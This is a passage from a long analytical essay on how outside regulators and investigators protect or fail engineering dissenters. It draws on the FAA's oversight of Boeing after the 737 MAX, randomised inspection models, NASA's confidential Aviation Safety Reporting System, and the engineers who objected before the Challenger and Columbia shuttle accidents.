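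FAA managers are entitled to overrule specialists, and some specialists ask for changes that would make an aircraft heavier or more expensive without making it noticeably safer. The cases that reach a congressional committee are also probably those where the specialist was right or very persistent. But the complaint wasn't limited to a few people. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff from February 2020, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees didn't report them. Among staff in the certification service, 56% thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

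Four years later, interviews by an expert panel suggested that this could undercut a unit member too. FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's own oversight team and the unit member, without consulting either. Tirole expected a principal to use an outside auditor to learn bad news that a supervisor was hiding. In these cases, Boeing's managers could instead bypass the people who had the bad news by going to the oversight team's superiors at the FAA.

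An outside reviewer can therefore fail its own dissenters much as a company can. The FAA's managers didn't depend on Boeing for their salaries, so independent pay is not enough to prevent this. Specialists inside the regulator also need managers who will listen, and a way to challenge those who don't.

In its public response to the House report, quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the FAA said its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs". It also said "we are a learning agency and welcome the scrutiny" and promised to work with the committee on improvements. Boeing said that "change is always hard" but that it was dedicated to doing the work.

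### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020. Several of its provisions bear directly on people who raise concerns:

- The FAA must approve each unit member individually and assign safety advisers who communicate with unit members directly.
- Employees of aircraft manufacturers, their contractors and their suppliers receive whistleblower protections similar to those that airline employees already had.
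- The FAA may not delegate work on critical safety features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to them.
- A panel of independent experts must examine safety management and safety culture at companies that both design and build large airliners under ODA, which in practice meant Boeing.

The rule about human responses was plainly written with MCAS in mind. If the FAA had checked for itself whether pilots would react within four seconds, someone might have asked Boeing for its simulator results. The FAA would then have learned of the bad results even if no unit member had reported them.

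The case of Martin Bickeboeller, a senior Boeing engineer on the 787, showed the need for better protection. He found that some parts listed in the engineering records for the plane's wings were missing from the manufacturing records and from the wings themselves. He filed internal complaints in 2009. By his account, Boeing removed him from the 787 programme before the FAA approved the plane's production in 2011, and gave him poor performance reviews. In 2014 he took a related complaint about a supplier to the FAA, which confirmed it and gave Boeing a plan to correct the problems.

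Outside scrutiny succeeded to the extent that Bickeboeller's concern reached someone with authority and the regulator agreed with him. But he had already lost his position on the programme, and in January 2020 he told Senate staff that neither Boeing nor the FAA had dealt adequately with the problems he had warned about.

The FAA missed the Act's September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough technical staff. Between May and July 2021, the FAA's Boeing office investigated whether members of the company's unit could work independently and share information without fear of retaliation. It found that 35% of respondents raised concerns about undue influence, and that Boeing's culture "appears to hamper" open communication with the FAA. One respondent described meetings where colleagues brought in an expert to argue against the respondent's position, adding, "This is something I have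 to stand up to often."

The fall from 39% in 2016 to 35% in 2021 is weak evidence of progress. The investigators interviewed only 32 Boeing staff, and the FAA planned to survey all 1,400 unit members later. Boeing had also begun reorganising its unit in 2021, so some changes had little time to take effect.

### What the expert panel found in 2024

The best test of the reforms is the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, which the Act's expert panel completed in February 2024. The panel spent a year reviewing more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

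The panel had some limits. The FAA chose the panel's members, one of whom managed the FAA office that certified Boeing's work, as the Act more or less required. Requests to Boeing went through two company contacts, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel had also signed confidentiality agreements, so it couldn't publish Boeing's proprietary information. It still criticised both Boeing and the FAA in detail.

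In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of the ODA unit from the business units and the engineers who designed the aircraft. In 2022 it gave unit members an ombudsperson, a neutral person they could consult about problems at work. The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation.

Boeing could still retaliate against unit members through their salaries and its furlough ranking, which affects who has to take unpaid leave when there is too little work. Some members described changes in how their managers treated them, or new assignments they hadn't asked for. This kind of punishment is easy to arrange because a manager can always give another reason for a small pay rise.

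The annual reviews created a similar problem. Boeing had to audit how well its engineering unit members performed their work for the FAA, and the supervisors who controlled the members' pay and careers took part in those audits. Suppose a unit member refuses to approve a wing fitting in April and the aircraft ships a week late. In December, the supervisor who had to explain the delay helps judge whether the unit member did the job properly. The supervisor may be fair, but the unit member can't count on that when deciding whether to approve the fitting.

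Parts of the reorganisation had also barely taken effect. Some engineering unit members had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. When the panel asked for figures that would show whether the reforms were working, Boeing didn't provide any.

Employees could report a problem through several channels, and many didn't understand which to use. Boeing preferred them to use its Speak Up system, but they doubted that it would keep them anonymous, and most preferred to tell their manager. The panel couldn't confirm that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. Managers might also have to investigate safety reports from staff whose pay and promotion they decided. Boeing already had a confidential reporting programme in Washington state, and the panel recommended extending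 it to all of the company's sites.

The panel's recommendation on informal questions is harder to judge. Some FAA employees had good relationships with unit members and asked them about matters outside their formal duties, such as suppliers and quality control. The panel told the FAA not to pressure unit members for this information, because doing so put them in an awkward position between the agency and their employer. That is fair to the unit members, but an FAA engineer who casually asked what else was worrying people might have heard about MCAS in 2016, when nobody had a formal duty to mention it. Unit members can still volunteer such information, but that takes more courage than answering a question.

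The panel's findings suggest that the Act improved the parts of the job that the FAA controls. The FAA can decide who becomes a unit member and give members someone to call, but it doesn't decide who gets promoted at Boeing. The engineers who talked to the panel were evidently still aware of that.

### Would more visibility have been enough?

The Senate Commerce Committee questioned three of the panel's members in April 2024. One of them, Javier de Luis, is an aerospace lecturer whose sister died in one of the MAX crashes. He described "a very real fear of retribution and payback" at Boeing. He thought that if enough people had seen the MCAS design, somebody would have objected to its dependence on one sensor. The committee's chair, Cantwell, disagreed with him about what had gone wrong, according to the transcript she published of her exchanges with the members (Cantwell, 2024, *Hearing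 on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*).

Cantwell replied that people had objected and nobody had listened. The House committee's evidence supports her account of Boeing, where unit members raised both the single sensor and the repeated activations. De Luis has a point about the FAA, since its staff can't support an objection they never hear. But the battery dispute suggests that they may not back an objection even when they know about it. The 2016 concern would have had a better chance if it had been more visible to the FAA, but someone there would still have had to be willing to delay the aircraft.

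The panel had given Boeing six months to prepare a plan in response to its recommendations, but the FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, cut this to 90 days. In its statement *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), updated that September, the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. It said it was tracking each one until completion.

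### The door plug, and what the FAA did next

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a plug covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. None of the 177 people on board was seriously injured. Four bolts were missing, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations* (2025). The FAA grounded the MAX 9 for about two weeks and limited Boeing to producing 38 MAX aircraft a month, a cap still in place in September 2025.

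This was a manufacturing failure rather than a design failure like MCAS, but the FAA's oversight was again part of the problem. According to Michigan Public (2025), the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight had fallen short, and that the FAA's checks on the company had been ineffective. More inspections would not have helped much if they had been equally ineffective.

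In September 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It had found hundreds of violations of quality rules at Boeing's Renton factory and at its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. It also found that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressured a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the aircraft didn't meet the standards.

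The expert panel was still at work during those months. Boeing had reorganised the unit, appointed an ombudsperson and trained managers not to interfere, but somebody still pressured a unit member to approve an aircraft. One incident isn't enough to tell how common such pressure was. The FAA didn't say in its announcement whether the unit member gave in or what happened to them afterwards, which is what other unit members would most want to know.

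The case does show the FAA publicly backing a unit member's judgement, a considerable change from overruling members in private. The proposed penalty mattered less because it was small for Boeing. The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority, but Boeing made nearly $20 billion in gross profit in 2018, enough to cover the whole penalty with less than an hour and a half's profit. Boeing had 30 days to respond to the proposal.

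Two weeks later the FAA gave Boeing back some of its delegated powers. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue them again for some of these aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's wider ODA authority for three years from June 2025, so that authority lasts until mid-2028 unless the FAA intervenes.

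The FAA had a reasonable argument for delegating, although the timing looks odd. It said that delegation would free its inspectors from issuing certificates for finished aircraft, so that they could observe critical stages of assembly. There they might notice an error such as four missing bolts. They would also check that Boeing's employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution.

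De Luis had more reason than most people to distrust delegation, but he told the Senate that some form of it was "here with us forever". He argued that the FAA can't employ the world's leading experts on every new technology, because those experts work at companies like Boeing. He said the agency needs engineers who know enough to question them and understand how their work affects the aircraft's safety.

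If de Luis is right, taking all certification away from Boeing's employees would mean giving it to people who know less about the aircraft. The panel asked Boeing and the FAA to consider a smaller reform, which would keep the unit members but stop Boeing supervisors from evaluating the work that members do for the FAA. Boeing would still pay their salaries, but a manager with an aircraft to deliver would have one less way to punish them for withholding approval.

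## How can an outsider use what insiders say without exposing them?

A Boeing unit member who refuses to approve an aircraft can't hide the refusal from the managers waiting to deliver it. An employee who tips off an inspector may be able to stay anonymous, since many channels, including those that audit committees have to run, accept complaints without a name. But if an inspector visits a factory only after receiving a tip, the manager knows as soon as the inspector arrives that somebody talked, and can probably guess who.

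Arthur Andersen's auditors probably exposed the WorldCom employee in Britain in much the same way. They appear only to have asked managers about the tip, which is ordinary for an auditor.

### Why some inspections should be random

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem as a game between a regulator, a manager who may be misbehaving, and an employee who knows about it. The employee can't prove anything, and the manager can threaten to retaliate if the regulator steps in. The manager secures silence with threats rather than with favours, which managers and workers used in Tirole's model.

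A manager can silence employees without finding out who talked, by threatening to punish everyone if an inspector turns up. If inspectors come only after a report, employees can avoid the punishment by keeping quiet, so the threat works and the manager never has to carry it out. A regulator who responds too reliably to reports may therefore stop receiving them. The solution is to make the response partly random, so that an inspection is weaker evidence that someone reported.

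For example, suppose an employee sends a report in 10 months out of every 100. The regulator inspects after every report and also in 20% of the 90 months without one, which adds 18 inspections. Of the 28 inspections, 10 followed a report, so a manager who sees an inspector can put the chance of a report at 10/28, or about 36%.

| Inspection policy | Inspections per 100 months | Chance of a report if the manager sees an inspection | Chance of a report if the manager sees none | Reports with no visible response |
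|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after a report | 10 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| After every report, and in 20% of quiet months | 28 | 36% | 0% | 0 |
| After 70% of reports, and in 20% of quiet months | 25 | 28% | 4% | 3 |
| Every month | 100 | 10% | No such month | 0 |

The drawback is that 18 of the 28 inspections start without a tip. Some of them are still useful, because a random visit can find a problem that nobody reported. But the regulator needs nearly three times as many visits as before, which would be difficult for an office as thinly staffed as the one that oversees Boeing for the FAA.

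Leaving some reports without a visible response also protects the employee. If the manager punishes people after every inspection, the risk an employee takes by reporting depends on how much the report raises the chance of an inspection. A report raises that chance from 20% to 100% under the second policy, but only to 70% under the third. Under the third policy, a month without an inspector also no longer proves that nobody reported. To get the manager's suspicion down to 28% through extra random visits alone, the regulator would need about 36 inspections per 100 months instead of 25.

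Leaving some reports unanswered at random works better for misconduct that goes on for years than for a single flaw that could soon kill people. A regulator who leaves three harassment reports in ten for a later visit may still catch the harasser, but no regulator would want to explain after a crash that it had ignored a warning because of a random draw. In the speak-up model, unanswered reports also lower p, the chance that anyone heeds the concern, so the employee gains some safety but loses some influence.

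### A test in two garment factories

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a related idea with 2,245 workers at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Workers were asked by telephone whether their supervisors had threatened or harassed them. For some of the workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of the answers as complaints, whatever the worker said. If the records leaked, a worker who was recorded as complaining could say that the survey had generated the complaint automatically.

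The researchers could still work out how common harassment was. Suppose the survey turns 20% of answers into complaints, and 24.8% of recorded answers are complaints. The extra 4.8 points come from the 80% of workers whose answers it left alone, so about 6% of workers (4.8 out of 80) actually reported harassment.

When interviewers in the factory survey asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment and 1.8% reported sexual harassment. Adding random complaints raised these rates by 290% and 271%. Reports of threats, which started at 9.9%, rose by 45%. In an older method, the respondent privately rolls a die to decide whether to answer truthfully, but frightened people can ignore the die and say no. The factory survey avoided this problem because its random complaints didn't depend on workers following such an instruction.

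This is good evidence that people say more when they can deny having said it. How far this applies to safety staff is less clear, because the company's senior leaders wanted the information and the workers only had to answer a question, whereas a dissenter usually has to start the conversation. The company also can't fairly fire a supervisor over one complaint that may have been generated by the survey method. The method would suit surveys like Boeing's in 2016 on undue pressure.

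*Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (2026) points out that the response to a hidden report can reveal it, so an outsider acting on an individual concern should have a reason for any intervention that doesn't depend on the report. For example, an inspector who hears about one valve could request the cold-weather records for every valve on the aircraft. This is convincing only if the inspector also makes such requests when nobody has complained.

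### How NASA came to collect pilots' mistakes

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has dealt with a version of this problem for 50 years. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

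The FAA first tried to collect such reports itself. Its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) offered to waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if one of them reported it within five days, with exceptions for accidents, crimes and serious misconduct. But it promised anonymity only on request and only as far as the law allowed, so pilots had to trust the agency that could suspend their licences.

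According to NASA's *ASRS*, the FAA quickly recognised that its enforcement role would put people off, and asked NASA to run the system because NASA had no power to punish them. The FAA still pays for most of it. NASA began taking reports in April 1976, and handles them in roughly this order:

1. Staff record the date when a report arrives by post or online.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they can send out an alert without identifying anyone.
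3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something.
4. NASA removes the identification strip, which carries the reporter's name and contact details, and returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy.
5. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, including the airline and revealing flight details (NASA, 2021).
6. Reports chosen for fuller analysis go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

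NASA knows who the reporter is for only a short time, and nobody knows afterwards. This is more useful than an anonymous letter because an analyst can ask the pilot what they meant before deleting the name.

NASA leaves names on only two kinds of report. It sends reports about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA. The FAA doesn't ask for any other reports and can't use them to punish anyone. The FAA says in its current rules, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

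Pilots have another reason to file. If the FAA learns of a violation from some other source, it can still investigate and record it, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if all of these are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
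- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip provides that proof, so the pilot decides whether to show it to the FAA. But the waiver covers only the FAA's penalties. A mechanic whose employer wants to punish them for complaining has to rely on NASA to keep their identity secret.

### What the reports can and can't do

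People evidently trust the system. Monthly reports now generally exceed 10,000, up from about 400 early on, and the total has passed 2.3 million, according to the system's newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026). In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots and only 260 from mechanics. The newsletter's breakdown has no separate category for the engineers who design aircraft.

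Many of the hazards are small and easy to fix. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport then said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, and it promised a correction. ASRS reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts non-essential activity at critical stages of a flight.

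NASA can pass on the information and ask for action, but it can't require anyone to act. According to Billings, one of the system's founders, the system sent out 130 alert bulletins in its first quarter and received 108 replies, and action was under way on 70. That was a respectable start without the power to give orders, though the figures don't show how many hazards were removed.

The reports are also poor evidence of how common a problem is. People choose whether to file them, and some file mainly to avoid a penalty. The FAA warns that nobody verifies most of the reports, and that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. If reports about a runway double, the runway may have become more dangerous, or a union may have reminded its members to file. A manager who wants to dismiss a concern can correctly cite these limitations.

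On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. *Pilots warned of safety concerns at Reagan National Airport for decades* (Christie, 2025) found at least 15 reports in NASA's system, going back to 1991, about aircraft and helicopters flying alarmingly close to each other there. A captain called the conflict with helicopters "an accident waiting to happen" in 1993.

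The FAA had much more to go on than fifteen reports in 34 years, which would be easy to miss among two million. In a presentation to the NTSB, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) counted more than 18 reports a year of such close calls across several reporting systems. Flight-tracking data supplied the rates that the reports lacked. Between 2018 and early 2025, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other about 66 times a month, and within 500 feet between five and six times a month.

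The people who could have used this information knew little about it. The NTSB listed the FAA's failures to review the available data and to act on recommendations as part of the accident's probable cause. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* notes that some of those recommendations came from local air traffic staff, so the FAA had also heard the concern directly. Price also reported that the FAA's air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues. Confidential reports gave people a safer way to warn the FAA, but the FAA did not move the helicopter route.

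### When the concern identifies its author

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because thousands of others fly the same routes and make the same mistakes. It's much harder to do this for a member of a six-person engineering team. If an inspector asks why nobody tested a valve below 5°C, and only one engineer has ever complained about that, the manager can tell who reported it. Random inspections don't help much here. They may leave the manager only 36% sure that anyone reported something, but asking about the valve removes that doubt.

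Deleting names and team numbers won't solve this. In the Bangladeshi factories, removing that information from the survey did not significantly increase reporting. When one worker on a team reported physical harassment, there was only a 14% chance that at least one teammate did too. An outsider who waits for a second complaint will therefore miss most of these cases, but acting on the first may expose the person who made it.

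The outsider can make the question vaguer to protect the engineer, but the details that identify the engineer are often the ones that make the concern worth investigating. Asking "Are you happy with your testing?" exposes nobody but probably won't get a useful answer. Sometimes it is best to ask the engineer whether they would rather risk being identified or risk the problem being missed, since they know the manager and will face the consequences.

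It's better if the outsider can ask for the information without needing a tip. If one of the four unit members who knew about the bad MCAS simulator test had told the FAA, and the FAA had then asked Boeing about it, Boeing would have had very few suspects. The 2020 rule on checking assumptions about human responses gives FAA engineers a reason to ask for such results whether or not anyone at Boeing has tipped them off.

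## What did outside scrutiny do for NASA's dissenting engineers?

NASA had been collecting confidential reports of pilots' mistakes for nearly ten years when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had argued against the launch the night before. In January 2003, other engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle Columbia's wing after a piece of foam hit it during launch. They didn't get the pictures, and Columbia broke up on its way home, killing seven more people.

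The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had been advising NASA since 1968, before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, but NASA could disregard its advice and keep flying. The bodies that investigated the accidents were much harder to ignore, because they took evidence in public and reported while the remaining shuttles were grounded.

### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol, a contractor, made the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments against hot gas. On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). No O-ring had flown below 53°F (12°C), and rubber hardens in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said that using a cold O-ring was like trying to shove a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

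He was testifying to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. The commission reconstructed a telephone conference that Thiokol's staff held the evening before the launch with managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters, and Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he wouldn't launch over the contractor's objection.

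Marshall's managers reasonably argued that cold could not be the whole explanation, because soot had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. When asked to put numbers on his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get better data on how O-rings behaved in the cold.

Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately but took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their sketches and photographs again until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of it.

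Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. He said Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which Thiokol couldn't do.

In a sense, Thiokol's engineers already had an outside reviewer, because NASA was the customer and checked the contractor's work. For years this had helped anyone at Thiokol who wanted another test, but it stopped helping once NASA wanted to launch. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, some people have also suggested that Thiokol's managers were worried about their chances of winning a new booster contract.

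Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, kept arguing with the NASA managers there during the break. He said that even if a 53°F limit was too strict, the motor was supposedly qualified only down to 40°F. He told them that if something went wrong, he wouldn't want to "stand up in front of board of inquiry" and defend the decision. His warning about future scrutiny didn't persuade them, probably because they expected the flight to succeed and so didn't expect an inquiry.

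### Who knew about the objection

The decision to launch normally went up a chain of four NASA managers, and the objection stopped halfway.

| Manager | Job | In the launch chain? | What he knew before the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Mulloy | Booster project manager at Marshall | Yes | He took part in the argument |
| Stanley Reinartz | Mulloy's boss at Marshall | Yes | He took part too, and decided not to pass it up |
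| William Lucas | Director of Marshall | No | Some people at Thiokol had been worried, and the matter was settled |
| Arnold Aldrich | Manager of the whole shuttle programme | Yes | Nothing about the objection |
| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight at NASA headquarters | Yes | Nothing about the objection |

Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to warn him that rough seas might cost NASA the boosters' parachutes. He didn't mention the long argument with Thiokol that had just ended. Mulloy thought the O-rings were an issue for his own level, and that he and his colleagues had resolved it. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, told Mulloy that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

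Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. That was easy to say after the accident, but the commission also thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the people who made the decision had known all the facts.

No safety staff were on the call either, because nobody thought to invite them. The Rogers Commission's chapter on NASA's "silent safety program" described how little independence safety staff had. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. At headquarters, the chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety and a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

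A better-staffed safety office would have had evidence of the O-ring problem to report. Inspectors had found only one problem with these joints in the shuttle's first nine flights, but gas leaked past the O-rings or eroded them on more than half of the next sixteen. Marshall's head of quality later admitted that anyone who had put the data together would have seen the pattern. In July 1985 Marshall also placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, which Mulloy then waived for six flights in a row. Aldrich and Moore didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

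The advisory panel had no role in individual launches, and nobody was going to telephone it at ten o'clock at night.

### What McDonald and Boisjoly got from the commission

President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission on 3 February, six days after the accident. A week later, in a closed session, McDonald heard NASA give an account of the teleconference that he thought was badly misleading. He stood up at the back of the room and told the commissioners that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F.

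Without him the commission might have taken much longer to learn about the objection. It soon had evidence to check managers' statements against. For example, Mulloy testified that everyone at NASA had known about the O-ring concerns and that the record of the pre-launch reviews would confirm it. The commission went through several inches of paper and found no mention of the concerns. Boisjoly gave the commission his memos, including one from July 1985 in which he had warned Thiokol of a catastrophe and loss of life if it didn't fix the joint.

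Sally Ride was both a commissioner and a serving NASA astronaut. In 2016, after her death, Kutyna told *Popular Mechanics* that she had walked up beside him in a corridor, handed him a sheet of NASA test results showing that O-rings stiffened in the cold, and walked away without speaking. He believed that she and whoever had given her the sheet could lose their jobs over it.

Kutyna therefore needed a way to raise the subject that didn't lead back to Ride. He invited another commissioner, the physicist Richard Feynman, to dinner, showed him an old car he was repairing, and remarked that the O-rings in its carburettor leaked when it was cold. Feynman took the hint. On 11 February he squeezed a piece of O-ring material in a clamp, dipped it in iced water in front of television cameras, and showed that it was slow to spring back. The story rests on Kutyna's word, since Ride never told it publicly.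 If it's accurate, it is a good example of an outsider using an insider's information without exposing the insider, because anyone could have thought to ask how cold affects rubber.

McDonald and Boisjoly had testified under their own names, and Thiokol took away much of their work. Rogers criticised the company for this at a public hearing in May. Representative Edward Markey then introduced a resolution to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts because of how it had treated its engineers. Thiokol gave in and made McDonald a vice president, in charge of redesigning the booster joints, which did not fail on any later shuttle flight.

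Boisjoly had opposed the launch at least as strongly as McDonald, but he left. By his account, Thiokol kept him away from NASA during the redesign, and colleagues shunned him for putting their jobs at risk. He went on sick leave in the summer of 1986, never returned to his old work, and later lectured on engineering ethics. Congress could threaten Thiokol's revenue until the company restored McDonald's position, but it could do much less about how Boisjoly's colleagues treated him. McDonald was also more senior, and Thiokol urgently needed someone NASA would trust to run the redesign.

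By the three-part test, the commission did a lot for the dissenters' reputations and saved one career. But the people who could have stopped the launch heard about the concern only after the launch.

### What survived of the Challenger reforms

NASA didn't fly another shuttle for 32 months. During that time it redesigned the joint, moved management of the shuttle programme to Washington and opened a headquarters safety office. The commission had wanted that office to have "direct authority" over safety across NASA, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), each human spaceflight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director.

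NASA fixed the joint properly because it could not credibly launch without doing so. But the shuttle could fly even if the safety office stayed weak, and once flights resumed in September 1988, NASA was under much less pressure to change its organisation.

In the ten years to 2003, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power. NASA cut staff and handed some safety oversight to contractors. The board concluded that by the time of the Columbia accident, NASA again had schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about hardware that didn't behave as expected.

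Outsiders had warned NASA about some of this. In 2000 the Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team, which NASA had set up after a wiring fault endangered a flight in 1999, reported that cost-cutting was weakening the programme's risk management. It told NASA not to accept a risk merely because previous flights had survived it. A NASA centre director led the team, so it was only partly external. But in April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety.

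NASA had replaced more than half of the panel's members the previous year. It said it wanted new people, but some of those who left suspected it was tired of their warnings. The two warnings described habits that would make a problem like foam damage hard to raise. Neither specifically predicted that foam would break a wing, so it would be unfair to use them to blame NASA for failing to prevent this accident. NASA could also accept everything in them without delaying a launch.

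### Rodney Rocha and the missing pictures

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers who reviewed the launch films could see the impact but not the damage. Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer at NASA's Johnson Space Center, helped lead the team assessing the damage. He asked his managers whether they could get an outside agency to help, by which he meant using military satellites and telescopes to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

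NASA staff tried three times to get these pictures. The Defense Department had begun to act on one request when Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had it cancelled on 22 January. She had found nobody with a formal requirement for images, but she hadn't asked Rocha's team. Without the pictures, the engineers could not show that the damage was serious enough to justify taking them. As with the Thiokol engineers, managers expected proof of danger when they should have asked for proof of safety.

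That day Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". In it he cited the NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but he never sent it to the managers because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads. He also stayed silent at a meeting of Ham's team two days later, and said afterwards that he had felt too far below her to speak.

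The accident board later published Rocha's email, and he kept his job. Before the accident, the email would have been one engineer's complaint about a settled decision, but publishing it afterwards helped show the public how NASA treated such complaints.

The pictures might not have saved the crew. At the board's request, NASA studied whether another shuttle, Atlantis, could have rescued the crew, and judged that a rescue would have been difficult but feasible. NASA would have had to discover the damage early in the flight, and almost everything would have had to go right.

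### Why the safety staff said so little

Unlike in 1986, safety staff attended the meetings about the foam. The board found that they were passive there and didn't give worried engineers a way to be heard. It traced much of this to their dependence on the shuttle programme for money and often for their jobs. That put them in roughly the position of an internal auditor whose budget the finance chief controls.

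The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted to separate engineers and safety staff from the shuttle programme in two ways. The first was an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would have "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them", according to the executive summary in the House Committee on Science's record, *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003). The second was a safety organisation with direct authority over safety staff at every level, much as the Rogers Commission had recommended 17 years earlier.

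If such an authority had existed in 1985, Mulloy could not have waived the launch constraint by himself. Someone with no stake in the launch date would have had to agree to each of the six waivers. The case for such an authority is weaker for Columbia, because a request for photographs isn't a waiver, and Rocha would still have needed to persuade an official to support his request during the flight.

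The board conducted more than 200 interviews, and about 400 NASA engineers supported its work, so many insiders could contribute to the review. But the board let NASA resume flying before it had carried out most of the organisational recommendations. In September 2003, Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the committee, was already complaining that NASA was "trumpeting changes in its safety organization" that didn't seem to address the problems the board had found.

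### Normalised deviance, or bosses getting their way?

The board relied heavily on the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had spent years studying Challenger for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that managers had mostly followed the rules, and that this was the problem, whereas most people had assumed they knowingly broke the rules to meet a deadline. Engineers found O-ring damage that the design didn't allow for, analysed it, decided it was tolerable and recorded their reasons. The accepted damage then became normal, which made the next, slightly worse case less alarming, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

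Columbia fits her account closely. The shuttle was never supposed to shed foam, but it did so on most flights for which NASA had pictures, and before Columbia's last flight it had returned safely each time. Boisjoly's testimony also fits. The chart he showed the night before the Challenger launch included Thiokol's reasons for continuing to fly with eroded O-rings, and he said these reasons had satisfied him in normal weather.

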